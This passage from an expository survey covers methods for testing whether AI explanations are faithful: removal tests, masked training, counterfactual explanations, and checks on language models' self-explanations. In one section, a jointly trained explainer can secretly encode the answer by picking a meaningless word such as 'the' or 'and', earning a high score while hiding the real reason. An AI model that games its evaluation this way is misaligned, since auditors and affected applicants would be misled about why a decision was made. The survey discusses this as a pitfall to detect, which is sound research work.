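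Suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% on fully masked ones. With half the words masked, accuracy is 80% if the words were picked at random and 60% if they were picked using the explanation. RACU is then 40%. A score of 100% would require accuracy to drop to its fully masked level as soon as masking began, and a negative score means that the explanation did worse than random selection.

Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, with a recurrent network and with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. No method was consistently best. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for the recurrent network and 56.7% for RoBERTa. Attention was among the best methods for the recurrent network on most datasets, which complicates the earlier conclusion against it. On short film-review sentences, though, attention scored 15.7%, compared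 with 37.8% for integrated gradients.

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the model can learn to infer the correct label from which words are masked. The tester computes each explanation for the correct label, so if "bad" is strong evidence that a review is negative, she masks it in the negative reviews. Where "bad" is still visible, it now suggests that the review is positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Performance on one dataset even rose slightly when more words were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more. Leakage may also partly explain why some heat maps scored worse than chance in the photograph experiments, since those maps differ from image to image in ways that could reveal the category.

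They also acknowledge that Recursive ROAR, like ROAR, scores a type of model on a task, not the particular model in use. A rejected applicant wants to know about the screener that rejected her, and the average faithfulness of explanations across retrained versions of that screener is only indirect evidence about the original.

### One model for full and partial inputs

Retraining would be unnecessary if the deployed model could already handle missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) train RoBERTa to do this. RoBERTa is originally trained to fill in hidden words, but typically only 12% or 15% of the words in a text are hidden, and it can lose the ability to handle gaps when developers fine-tune it (train it further) for a specific task. During fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues therefore leave half the examples in every batch complete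 and mask a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%, in each of the others. The same model can then handle both complete and partial inputs, and they call it a faithfulness measurable model.

Training the model with random masks requires the developer to plan for explanations before deployment, but it lets the tester measure the model that people will actually use. The tester masks words in rounds of 10% and recomputes the explanation each time, as in Recursive ROAR, but never retrains the model. Because the model saw only random masks in training, it also could not have learned what an explanation's choice of words reveals about the answer.

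Madsen and colleagues tested this training on 16 datasets. Performance on complete texts didn't fall on average, although the larger of two RoBERTa models sometimes failed to train properly on two of the datasets. They then masked every word, leaving only the length of the text. A model should still do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while the models trained with masking matched it.

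Between those extremes, nobody knows what the right performance would be, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs. The test records the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts. For each new text, it measures how unusual the activations are compared with those records, then combines the results into one p-value without inflating the rate of false alarms. They applied the test to texts masked according to each explanation method, because these could be stranger inputs than randomly masked texts. The texts consistently passed when the model had been trained with masking, but failed on most datasets when it had not. A few datasets failed at 100% masking even when the model had been trained with masking, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to how few fully masked texts the validation data contained.

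Passing the test is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that there is no problem. The paper acknowledges this and notes that few other suitable tests exist.

Masking also makes a slightly different comparison from deletion. A screener trained this way learns to predict the decision from whatever remains. If the tester masks "women's", the input still shows that a word is hidden, and the screener may infer it from the name of a women's college elsewhere in the CV. The change in output then measures the effect of hiding the word, which may differ from the effect of submitting a CV that never contained it. An auditor who wants to measure the second effect should still submit the edited CV.

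### How large is the gain?

Madsen's *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?* summarises the results for a wider audience and describes explanations as two to five times more accurate than before. The comparison uses the absolute values of integrated gradients scores on the eight datasets shared by the two studies. The table gives the RACU scores for RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Recursive ROAR | Model trained with masking | Ratio |
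|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions, task 1 | 48.2% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Synthetic questions, task 2 | 42.0% | 98.3% | 2.3 |
| Synthetic questions, task 3 | −27.9% | 100.9% | – |
| Anaemia records | 12.5% | 52.1% | 4.2 |
| Diabetes records | 26.1% | 90.5% | 3.5 |
| Short film-review sentences | 32.9% | 45.3% | 1.4 |
| Sentence pairs | 56.7% | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| Long film reviews | 35.1% | 35.4% | 1.0 |

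The claim roughly fits four of the eight datasets. On three others the gain is small or absent, and on the third synthetic task the score rises from below zero, so the ratio is not meaningful. The largest ratios are also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the older diabetes score runs from about 1% to 38%.

A large rise in the score doesn't mean that the explanations improved by the same factor. The two studies used different models, and leakage may have lowered the Recursive ROAR scores, so some of the gain could come from better measurement rather than more faithful explanations. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect. They also didn't measure faithfulness without the new training, because the masked inputs would then be out of distribution and the measurement invalid.

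### Searching for the best score

Once scoring an explanation takes little computation, one can search for the one with the highest score. The simplest approach is leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the output falls. This can miss words that affect the output only when masked together. In the three-word screener used earlier, masking *a* or *b* alone changes nothing because the other takes its place, so leave-one-out puts *c* first. The ranking *c*, *a*, *b* gives an average fall of 0.45, while *a*, *b*, *c* gives 0.48.

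Beam search, which Edin and colleagues used to find the highest and lowest possible scores, can find the better ranking. If it keeps two partial rankings at a time, one starts with *c* and the other with *a*. The next step tries every remaining word, and masking *b* after *a* lowers the output by 0.60, which puts that ranking ahead of any that starts with *c*. Zhou and Shah (2022) proposed using beam search this way in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, and Madsen and colleagues ran it on their masked models with ten partial rankings.

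On short film-review sentences, beam search scored 187%, leave-one-out 171% and integrated gradients 106%. These versions keep the sign of each word's score, so they can distinguish words that support the correct answer from words that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can push the model to the wrong answer, which lowers performance below its fully masked level and raises the score above 100%. Leave-one-out beats integrated gradients on seven of the eight datasets in the table when the signs are kept, but on only three when they are dropped.

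Beam search sometimes scores below leave-one-out because following ten partial rankings doesn't guarantee finding the best one. It is also slow for long texts. On 1,000 passages from the second synthetic task, it took almost 21 hours on one graphics processor, while leave-one-out took 39 minutes. Madsen and colleagues considered it infeasible for the long film reviews and hospital records.

One objection is that this fits the explanation to the test. The search looks for a high score, so finding one is weak evidence for the explanation, and any flaw in the measure will shape the result. Zhou and Shah respond by treating every measure as a definition of the explanation that scores best on it. If the measure correctly states what people want, there is no reason to prefer a lower-scoring explanation just because it wasn't found by searching for a high score. They also report that their explanations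 did about as well as existing methods such as LIME, or better, on a suite of evaluations.

This reply seems right for a narrow claim. If a tool's stated purpose is to find the order of masking words that lowers the output fastest, finding that order by search is not cheating. But people can read too much into the ranking. For the three-word screener, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* has the best possible comprehensiveness, but masking from the bottom of the same ranking gives an average fall of 0.45, which is close to the worst possible sufficiency. The search does not show which of the two measures people should want.

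The reply also depends on the model handling missing words well. In an ordinary model, a search for the most damaging removals may find the ones the model handles worst. According to Madsen and colleagues, Zhou and Shah treated this out-of-distribution problem as separate from their idea, and training with masking addresses it. Even so, the score that guided the search isn't independent evidence for the explanation, so a developer would need to check the result with another test.

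### Training the model to suit the explanation

A developer can go further and train the model until a chosen explanation method describes it well. One way is to add a penalty to the training objective for errors in the explanation's predictions of what removing words will do. The penalty could be infidelity, the average squared error of those predictions. No list of scores can describe the three-word screener exactly, because it adds 0.60 whether the input contains *a*, *b* or both. With a strong enough penalty, the network might learn to add 0.30 for each of them instead, and the scores 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25 would then predict the effect of every deletion perfectly.

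The explanation would be faithful to the new screener, not the original. In the new screener, one mention of "women's" would count half as much as two, whereas in the original a second mention made no difference. If the old rule predicted the training labels better, the new screener would be less accurate. The developer would also have to test the forecasts on new CVs and on kinds of deletion that the penalty didn't cover.

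Training can at least change how well an existing explanation method works. Madsen and colleagues suspect that their gradient-based explanations scored higher partly because masking made the model more robust to missing information. They cite earlier research on images in which gradient methods performed better on robust models. Their experiment cannot separate this effect from the removal of leakage, so the evidence is at most suggestive.

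Another approach trains an explainer, which selects a few words from the CV, together with a predictor that sees only those words. As with the snippet models described earlier, the selection can hide the real reason. Because training rewards the pair for correct answers, the explainer can even work out the answer itself and pass it to the predictor in code. It might select "the" whenever the answer is "no" and "and" whenever it is "yes", and the predictor would learn to read this code. A single meaningless word is enough because a yes-or-no decision needs only one bit of information. The rationale would get an excellent sufficiency score from the predictor without showing why the CV failed.

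*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and co-authors, 2021) described this problem and proposed judging the selected words with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. This predictor was not trained with the explainer, so it has not learned the code. If 80% of applicants get a "no", it should give "no" a probability of about 0.8 when it sees only "the", however confident the original pair was. The paper also used a predictor trained this way to train the explainer, so that passing on the answer in code would earn no reward.

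The coded rationale resembles the leakage in ROAR. In both cases, the choice of words depends on the answer, so a model trained on those choices can learn to infer the answer from them. This makes a good explanation look bad in ROAR, because performance stays high after the important words are removed, and makes an empty explanation look good when the explainer is jointly trained. Training on random masks helps with both problems because random masks don't depend on the answer.

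### Generative language models

These results come from image classifiers and fairly small text classifiers. The larger of the two RoBERTa models has 355 million parameters, and neither writes text the way a chatbot does. Madsen and colleagues leave generative models to future work, though they mention that Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to such models in 2021, for explanations that pick out a short list of words. Madsen and colleagues suggest masking random input words during training while the model still learns to generate text as usual, and they expect this to be harder than it was for RoBERTa.

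The remedies require very different amounts of computation. Madsen counts ten retrainings for each combination of dataset and explanation method under the older approach. With four methods and five repetitions, as in the Recursive ROAR study, one dataset requires 200 training runs. Training with masking needs one run, or five with repetitions, although each may take about twice as many passes through the data. Even one run can be expensive for a large language model, and an auditor who only rents access usually cannot retrain the model at all.

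Two studies from 2026 handle this differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful only if the model has been prepared for altered inputs, so developers have to provide for this in training. Teofili and colleagues asked language models to match records, then masked features and reran the models. Their removal tests therefore rely on the models handling masked inputs well, and a large fall in performance could partly reflect a failure to do so.

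An auditor without access to training can tell the model that some of the text is redacted, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) does. This assumes that the model treats a redaction as missing information. A CV screener might instead treat it as a sign that the applicant has something to hide. The auditor can partly check this by redacting the entire CV. If the screener rejects the fully redacted CV much more confidently than its usual rejection rate justifies, the redactions themselves are affecting the output, and a removal test that uses them will give misleading scores.

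## Scoring counterfactual explanations

Removal tests can be unreliable because a network may handle missing words badly. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by supplying a complete changed input. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check this by rerunning it with the income changed to £45,000 and the rest of the application unchanged.

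A counterfactual explanation claims only that a certain input gets a certain output, which makes it easier to check than any other kind of explanation. It doesn't have to describe the network's internal parts or explain why people repay loans. If a model scores applicants higher for being Capricorns, a counterfactual that changes the birthday can show this accurately, even if star signs don't predict repayment. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* argues that tests based on a model's outputs measure only whether those outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are faithful to its inner workings. This objection has less force for counterfactuals because they make no claim about those inner workings.

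### Validity, minimality and realism

A counterfactual is valid if the output changes as claimed. It is minimal if no smaller change to the input would have the same effect, and realistic if the changed input resembles those the model receives in practice. Researchers often call realism "plausibility", but here the term describes the input, not how convincing the explanation is.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice her debts is at least £25,000. For an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000, this figure is £10,000, so the model refuses her. The table shows four counterfactuals she might receive, with two measures of how large the change is. One adds up the changes in pounds. The other, Gower's distance, divides each change by the range of that feature in the data and averages over the features. Here the range is £100,000 for income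 and £20,000 for debts.

| Changed application | Income minus twice debts | Output | Change in pounds | Gower's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000 | £20,000 | Refused | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Income of £45,000 | £25,000 | Approved | 15,000 | 0.075 |
| Income of £90,000 | £70,000 | Approved | 60,000 | 0.30 |
| Debts of £2,500 | £25,000 | Approved | 7,500 | 0.19 |

The counterfactual with an income of £40,000 is false, and the other three are valid. But the applicant learns very little from the one with £90,000, since it would be just as true if she needed to earn £31,000 or £89,000. She might give up on a loan that a much smaller raise would get her. A lender could send everyone the same counterfactual, with an income of £10 million and no debts, and score 100% on validity.

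The distance measure determines which valid counterfactual is minimal. Measured in pounds, the smallest sufficient change is to her debts, but by Gower's distance it is to her income. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They also point out that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, because people can change some things more easily than others, and suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

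Minimality is also much harder to check than validity. To show that £45,000 is the lowest sufficient income to the nearest thousand pounds, a tester may have to try all 14 incomes from £31,000 to £44,000. If an application has ten features with ten possible values each, there are ten billion possible applications, and a smaller change could involve any combination of features.

A counterfactual that changes as little as possible can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to some variables while all others stay constant. But someone whose income rises by half has often changed jobs, so an application with the new income and the old job may not describe any real person. Wachter and colleagues therefore allow counterfactuals that change several variables together, such as income and career.

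### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues treat finding a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original input, *M* the model and *y*⁺ the desired output. In the form given by Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, the method looks for the changed input *x′* that minimises

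loss(*M*(*x′*), *y*⁺) + *λ* · *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, *d* is the counterfactual's distance from the original input *x*, and *λ* sets how much that distance counts. If the model is differentiable, gradient descent starting from *x* can lower the total.

The result depends on *λ*. Suppose that only the applicant's income can change, that the loss is the square of her shortfall from £45,000 in thousands of pounds, and that *d* is the rise in her income in thousands. With *λ* = 2, the total is 30 at £45,000 but 29 at £44,000, so the search returns an income that the model still rejects. A smaller *λ* brings the answer closer to the cutoff. A well-designed tool therefore runs the model on each result and keeps only valid counterfactuals. With a neural network, the search can also get stuck on a change that is smaller than similar alternatives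 but not the smallest possible, so the method doesn't guarantee minimality.

### Can a realistic counterfactual be less faithful?

On images, the nearest counterfactual can look unlike the class the network assigns to it. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then tried to turn a nine into a seven. The nearest-change method returned an image that looked almost exactly like the original nine, yet the network confidently labelled it a seven. Another method, REVISE, returned an image that looked much more like a real seven. REVISE searches among the images that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce.

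Both counterfactuals are valid, though most people would probably prefer the realistic one. Its realism comes from the second network, so it could look like a proper seven even if the digit reader accepted odd shapes as sevens. The nearly unchanged nine shows that a tiny alteration can make the digit reader misclassify an image, which its developer would want to know.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which a counterfactual should look like a typical member of the target class *as the model has learned it*. To find out what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's score for the class, adding a little noise each time. They measure how unfaithful a counterfactual is by its distance from the resulting samples, and how unrealistic it is by its distance from real training examples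 of the class. Their method, ECCCo, favours counterfactuals with a high model score for the target class and low uncertainty. The table gives their results on California housing data, where lower numbers are better.

| Networks | Method | Distance from the model's samples (unfaithfulness) | Distance from real examples (lack of realism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nearest change | 4.04 | 1.13 |
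| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also trained to model the inputs | Nearest change | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to model the inputs | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also trained to model the inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful of the three and the least realistic. For networks that had also learned what real inputs look like, ECCCo's and REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally faithful, and both were fairly realistic. So a realistic counterfactual can be less faithful than an odd one, mainly when the model has learned something odd. But more realism didn't always mean less faithfulness, since REVISE's counterfactuals were both more realistic and more faithful than those made by the nearest change.

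The comparison somewhat favours ECCCo, because its search raises the same model score that is used to generate the samples for measuring faithfulness. The definition of faithfulness also concerns what a typical approved application looks like to the model, whereas a refused applicant wants to know where refusal turns into approval. Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactuals closer to the original input tended to be *less* faithful by their definition, so a single counterfactual is unlikely to show both. The applicant needs a realistic change she could make, while a developer looking for faults should also see unrealistic ones.

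### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can write a counterfactual itself, without any search. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tests such explanations with a self-consistency check. The researchers ask the model to classify a text, then to make as few edits as possible so that the answer becomes the opposite. They then give it the edited text in a fresh session and see whether its answer changes. In the same session, the model might give the new answer only because the earlier request called for it.

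The paper applies the same check to the lists of important words described earlier, and to texts in which the model itself has redacted the important words. These explanations pass if the model can no longer classify the remaining text, so the prompt allows it to answer "unknown".

The researchers tested five chat models from 2023: Llama 2 (70 billion and 7 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion and 7 billion), and Mistral (7 billion). The tasks were judging film reviews, answering simple questions about where someone is, answering multiple-choice questions about stories, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

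| Explanation | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Falcon on every task; Llama 2 and Mistral inconsistent on the other tasks |
| List of important words | Llama 2 70B on sentence pairs and location questions; Mistral on film reviews | The smaller Llama 2 and Falcon models |
| Redacted text | Falcon 40B on film reviews and stories; Llama 2 70B much as for lists of words | Falcon 40B on location questions, where it did worse than Falcon 7B |

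Rewording the prompts made little difference to the largest Llama 2 model. But no kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks, and the paper concludes that people should not trust self-explanations in general. The models are old, so these results are mostly of historical interest, though later studies still use the check.

The researchers had to count only texts that the model had classified correctly, because they prompted the model for the opposite of the true label. If the model had misclassified a text, it would already have given the opposite label, so its explanation could pass without changing the text. This restriction leaves explanations of mistakes untested, and those are often the ones people most need.

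A bigger problem is that the check measures validity but not minimality. In one example from the paper, a reviewer complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly is awful and seems to take place in America. Asked to make as few edits as possible, Llama 2 rewrote nearly the whole review as praise and called the film a must-see. It then classified the new text as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. Almost any classifier would have labeled that text positive, so the counterfactual doesn't show which words led this model to label the original negative.

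### Asking for the smallest change

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measures minimality exactly by using tables small enough to run a model on every possible input. In one, the model uses age and education to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations). In another, it uses floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations). In the third, it uses age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict heart disease (1,936 combinations).

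They turned each row into text and tested seven language models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Once they had a model's answer for every row, they could look up the nearest row *x*_min with the opposite answer. They then measured how much further than necessary each valid counterfactual went:

excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x′*) − *d*(*x*, *x*_min).

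Here *d* is Gower's distance, which is at most 1, so an excess of 0.16 means the counterfactual overshot by 16% of the span of the data. One prompt asked only for a counterfactual, and another asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer and explained how to measure the change.

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Validity on income data, average of the models | 97.14% | 36.30% |
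| Exact minimal counterfactual found, average over models and datasets | 2.89% | 14.9% |
| o3's validity | 100% on all three datasets | About 40% |
| o3's mean excess distance (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the models could change anything, they often made far larger changes than necessary. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest one in the data 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually changed too little. On the income data, nearly two thirds of these counterfactuals were invalid, meaning that the change did not alter the model's prediction. The low excess distances for this prompt overstate how well the models did, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, and a tiny edit is mostly valid when the original input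 was already close to the decision boundary.

No model found the smallest possible change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Asking for the smallest change made both DeepSeek models worse at finding it on the income data, where the larger one fell from 19.7% to 4.2%.

Mayne and colleagues also ruled out several simple explanations for this trade-off, mostly by testing Llama 3.3. On house prices, the trade-off also appeared with three other distance measures. All of the model's unconstrained counterfactuals were valid, compared with 12% to 15% of its minimal ones. Twenty rewordings of each prompt gave similar results. Unstable answers weren't the main cause, since 91.4% of the model's invalid counterfactuals on the income data remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

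Some models had trouble with the distances. When Mayne and colleagues asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the models that don't reason at length before answering were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time and o3 was always right, but they still wrote poor counterfactuals.

The more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of reasoning by the larger DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt at such a prediction. The model often wrote as if the decision boundary belonged to some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that common training methods never reward a model for predicting what it would say in a separate session. This explanation seems plausible, although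 written reasoning may not show everything a model computes.

The three datasets are artificial and very simple. That should have made the task easier, because a short program can find the exact answer by trying every row. Newer models have since replaced all seven that were tested, and we can't tell from the study whether the newer ones do better.

### Larger models and different prompts

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report a strong effect of size. They ran the self-consistency check on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. Averaged over prompts, the smallest Llama model's counterfactuals changed its own answer on 4% of film reviews,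 compared with 89% for the largest. Across all settings, each doubling in model size raised this rate by about 12 percentage points.

The two findings are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues could not measure minimality. They report how close each edited text was to the original, but the smallest edit that would have changed the answer is unknown. With the plain prompt, the largest Qwen model changed its answer on 94% of film reviews, with edits that averaged 22% of the length of the text. Some of those edits may have exceeded the minimum by as much as o3's edits did in the house examples. The success rate also needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no question, a model whose answer changed at random after any edit would pass about half the time, so the smallest Qwen model's 53% on sentence pairs is hardly evidence that it understands its own behavior.

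Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. In most settings this gave the smallest edits and the most overlap with words that people had marked as important, so the explanations looked more sensible to people. The researchers say the prompt lowered faithfulness, but their figures are more mixed. On average, its counterfactuals changed the model's answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the plain prompt and 65% when the model could see its original answer while writing the counterfactual. For the three largest Qwen models, it did worse than the plain prompt on both tasks.

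### Training on explanations that pass

If models lack practice at predicting themselves, training might help, but nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds explanations that are more likely to pass the check. For each text, the researchers used leave-one-out to find the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They used that word as the list of important words and the text without it as the redacted text. For the counterfactual, they had the model replace the word with one that suited its second most likely answer.

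They trained two Tulu 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such examples for each task and kind of explanation. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, compare pairs of sentences and sort news by topic. The table shows how often the larger model's one-word explanations passed the check before and after training.

| Explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
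|---|---|---|---|
| Important word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Redacted text | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Counterfactual | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 cases across both models. Training on the correct answers to the tasks gave no such general improvement, so the gains came from the explanations.

The scores for important words look low even after training because redacting a single word often doesn't change the answer. When the researchers redacted the most influential word in each tweet, the smaller model's answer changed only 34% of the time, so 34% is roughly the highest possible score. Training raised the smaller model's score from 12% to 30%, close to that limit.

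Training on lists of important words for tweets also improved the model's redactions and counterfactuals for tweets. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* had proposed this kind of test to check whether a model has learned to explain itself or only to pass one check. The result is encouraging, but these explanations are closely related, because a model that has learned which word matters most can list it, redact it or replace it. Transfer to new tasks was less consistent, and only the lists of important words improved reliably. Creating the training examples also requires rerunning the model without each word. A developer who can do this for a given text could show the user the result directly, so training is useful mainly if it avoids those runs later.

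### Running the counterfactual before showing it

A tool that reruns the model while building a counterfactual can guarantee validity. In their record-matching study, Teofili and colleagues compared such tools with self-explanations from Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the explanations changed whole fields, such as a camera's model name, average validity ranged from 63% to 81% for the language models' own counterfactuals and from 82% to 100% for the tools' counterfactuals.

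One of these tools, CERTA, copies values from a third record into one of the original two until the answer flips. Its counterfactuals were valid every time because it uses only changes that have already flipped the answer. A company could get the same guarantee for self-written counterfactuals by running each one before showing it and discarding the failures. This takes only one extra run per counterfactual, but it doesn't make them minimal.

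Teofili and colleagues also checked whether a model's counterfactuals agreed with its importance scores. For every model and prompt, fewer than half of the fields that the counterfactuals changed were among those the model had scored highest. For single words, the overlap was at most 5%.

This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that either explanation is false. In the three-word screener described earlier, deleting *c* lowers the probability of "no" more than deleting any other single word. But the answer changes only if the probability falls below one half, and the smallest deletion that does this removes *a* and *b*. So an accurate list of single-word effects would put *c* first, even though an accurate minimal counterfactual would leave *c* in place.

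## Explanations a language model writes after answering

A written explanation is harder to test than a counterfactual. Suppose a language model rejects the CV and then writes, "The role needs someone more senior, and her background is a little light." This could mean that her two years' experience affected the answer, that only her experience did, or that she would have passed with five years. The explanation also uses words that aren't in the CV, such as "senior", so a tester can't delete them and rerun the model, as they could with highlighted words. But free text can express things that highlighting can't, such as background knowledge the model relied on.

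To score such text, researchers therefore have to decide which claim about it to test. They have mainly tested three: that the explanation names the inputs that changed the answer, that it depends on the same inputs as the answer, and that it helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend heavily on the measure. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two measures to explanations that four language models wrote about their own answers. One averages three checks. The other edits the explanation to support a different answer, shows it to the model, and counts the original as faithful if the model switches to that answer. The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. Some of this disagreement may come from the labelling, because the researchers counted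 only the top quarter of scores on the averaged measure as faithful. If the other measure labelled 75% of the explanations faithful, the two would have to disagree on at least half.

### Naming what changed the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the inserted-word test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. The test inserts words into an input and, if they change the model's answer, counts its explanation as unfaithful if it mentions none of them. They trained versions of T5, an early language model, to give an answer and an explanation for each input. They also trained a helper model to fill gaps in a text with words that suited a given answer. They used the helper to generate words that suited a different answer, and inserted these at four random positions, trying four candidates at each. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs.

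In one example, the input described a man in a black suit, and the model had to decide whether "a tall person in a suit" followed from the description. It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the phrase was changed to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". That answer is sensible, since the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

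The table shows the model setup with the most failures on each dataset.

| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Explanations of those answers that omitted the inserted words | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Common-sense questions | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Spotting the implausible sentence | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The last column depends on how hard the tester searches, so it is not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues point out that trying more positions and words would probably find more failures. An insertion might also shift the model's focus to another part of the text, in which case an explanation that omits the inserted word could still be right. They expect this to be rare but did not test it. Because the test scores explanations of altered inputs, it can show that a CV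 screener's explanations sometimes leave out a decisive word, but not whether the explanation of a rejected applicant's original CV was faithful.

The same paper's second test checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer. A model answered that "The people are having a chat before going into the work building" didn't follow from a description of people talking outside a building. Its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned this explanation into a new input, asking whether "They are having a chat" follows from "People are talking". The model answered yes, which contradicts its explanation. This test flagged up to 40% of the explanations on the implausible-sentence task. But it relies on explanations with a predictable form, and the researchers could convert fewer than half of the explanations for sentence pairs.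 *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) builds test inputs from the logic of an explanation and depends on similar templates.

A model's reason for a rejection can often be tested more simply, by supplying what the candidate supposedly lacked and asking the model again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses this test. An auditor could apply it to the CV by raising the applicant's experience from two years to five. If the answer is still "no", her experience was not the only obstacle. The explanation could still be partly true, since the screener might reject anyone with too little experience and also anyone whose CV contains "women's".

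### Credit for leaving things out

A model could pass the inserted-word test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore also check how often explanations mention inserted words that made little difference. They also object that the original test only registers a change in the top answer. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't count.

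They measure an insertion's impact by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it, *P* and *Q*:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|, summed over the possible answers *y*.

In one example, a model had to decide whether four horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. It assigned a probability of 75% to "neutral" and 23.6% to "contradiction". When the researchers inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, these probabilities changed to 4.9% and 94.4%, a distance of 0.70. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model can't raise its score by copying the input into its explanations, because they would then mention every inserted word regardless of its impact.

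The table shows the scores of Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers afterwards.

| Task | Explanations that omitted a word that changed the answer (lower is better) | Correlation between impact and mention (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting the implausible sentence | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the common-sense questions scored best on the original test and worst on the new one. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned unimportant words as well as important ones.

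*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 75 models, tested a version that ignores probabilities and records only whether the answer changed. This version's scores accounted for 92% of the variance in the graded scores, compared with 9% for the original test. So most of the improvement seems to come from penalising irrelevant mentions, and the probabilities add fairly little. The simpler version can therefore be used on commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

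The correlation has a flaw of its own, which is that it depends on how often insertions change the answer. Let *h* be the share of decisive insertions that the explanations mention, *f* the share of harmless ones they mention, and *k* the number of decisive insertions divided by the number of harmless ones. The simpler score is then

√*k* (*h* − *f*) / √[(*hk* + *f*)((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*)].

Suppose a model can write short explanations, which mention few words of either kind, or long ones, which mention many of both.

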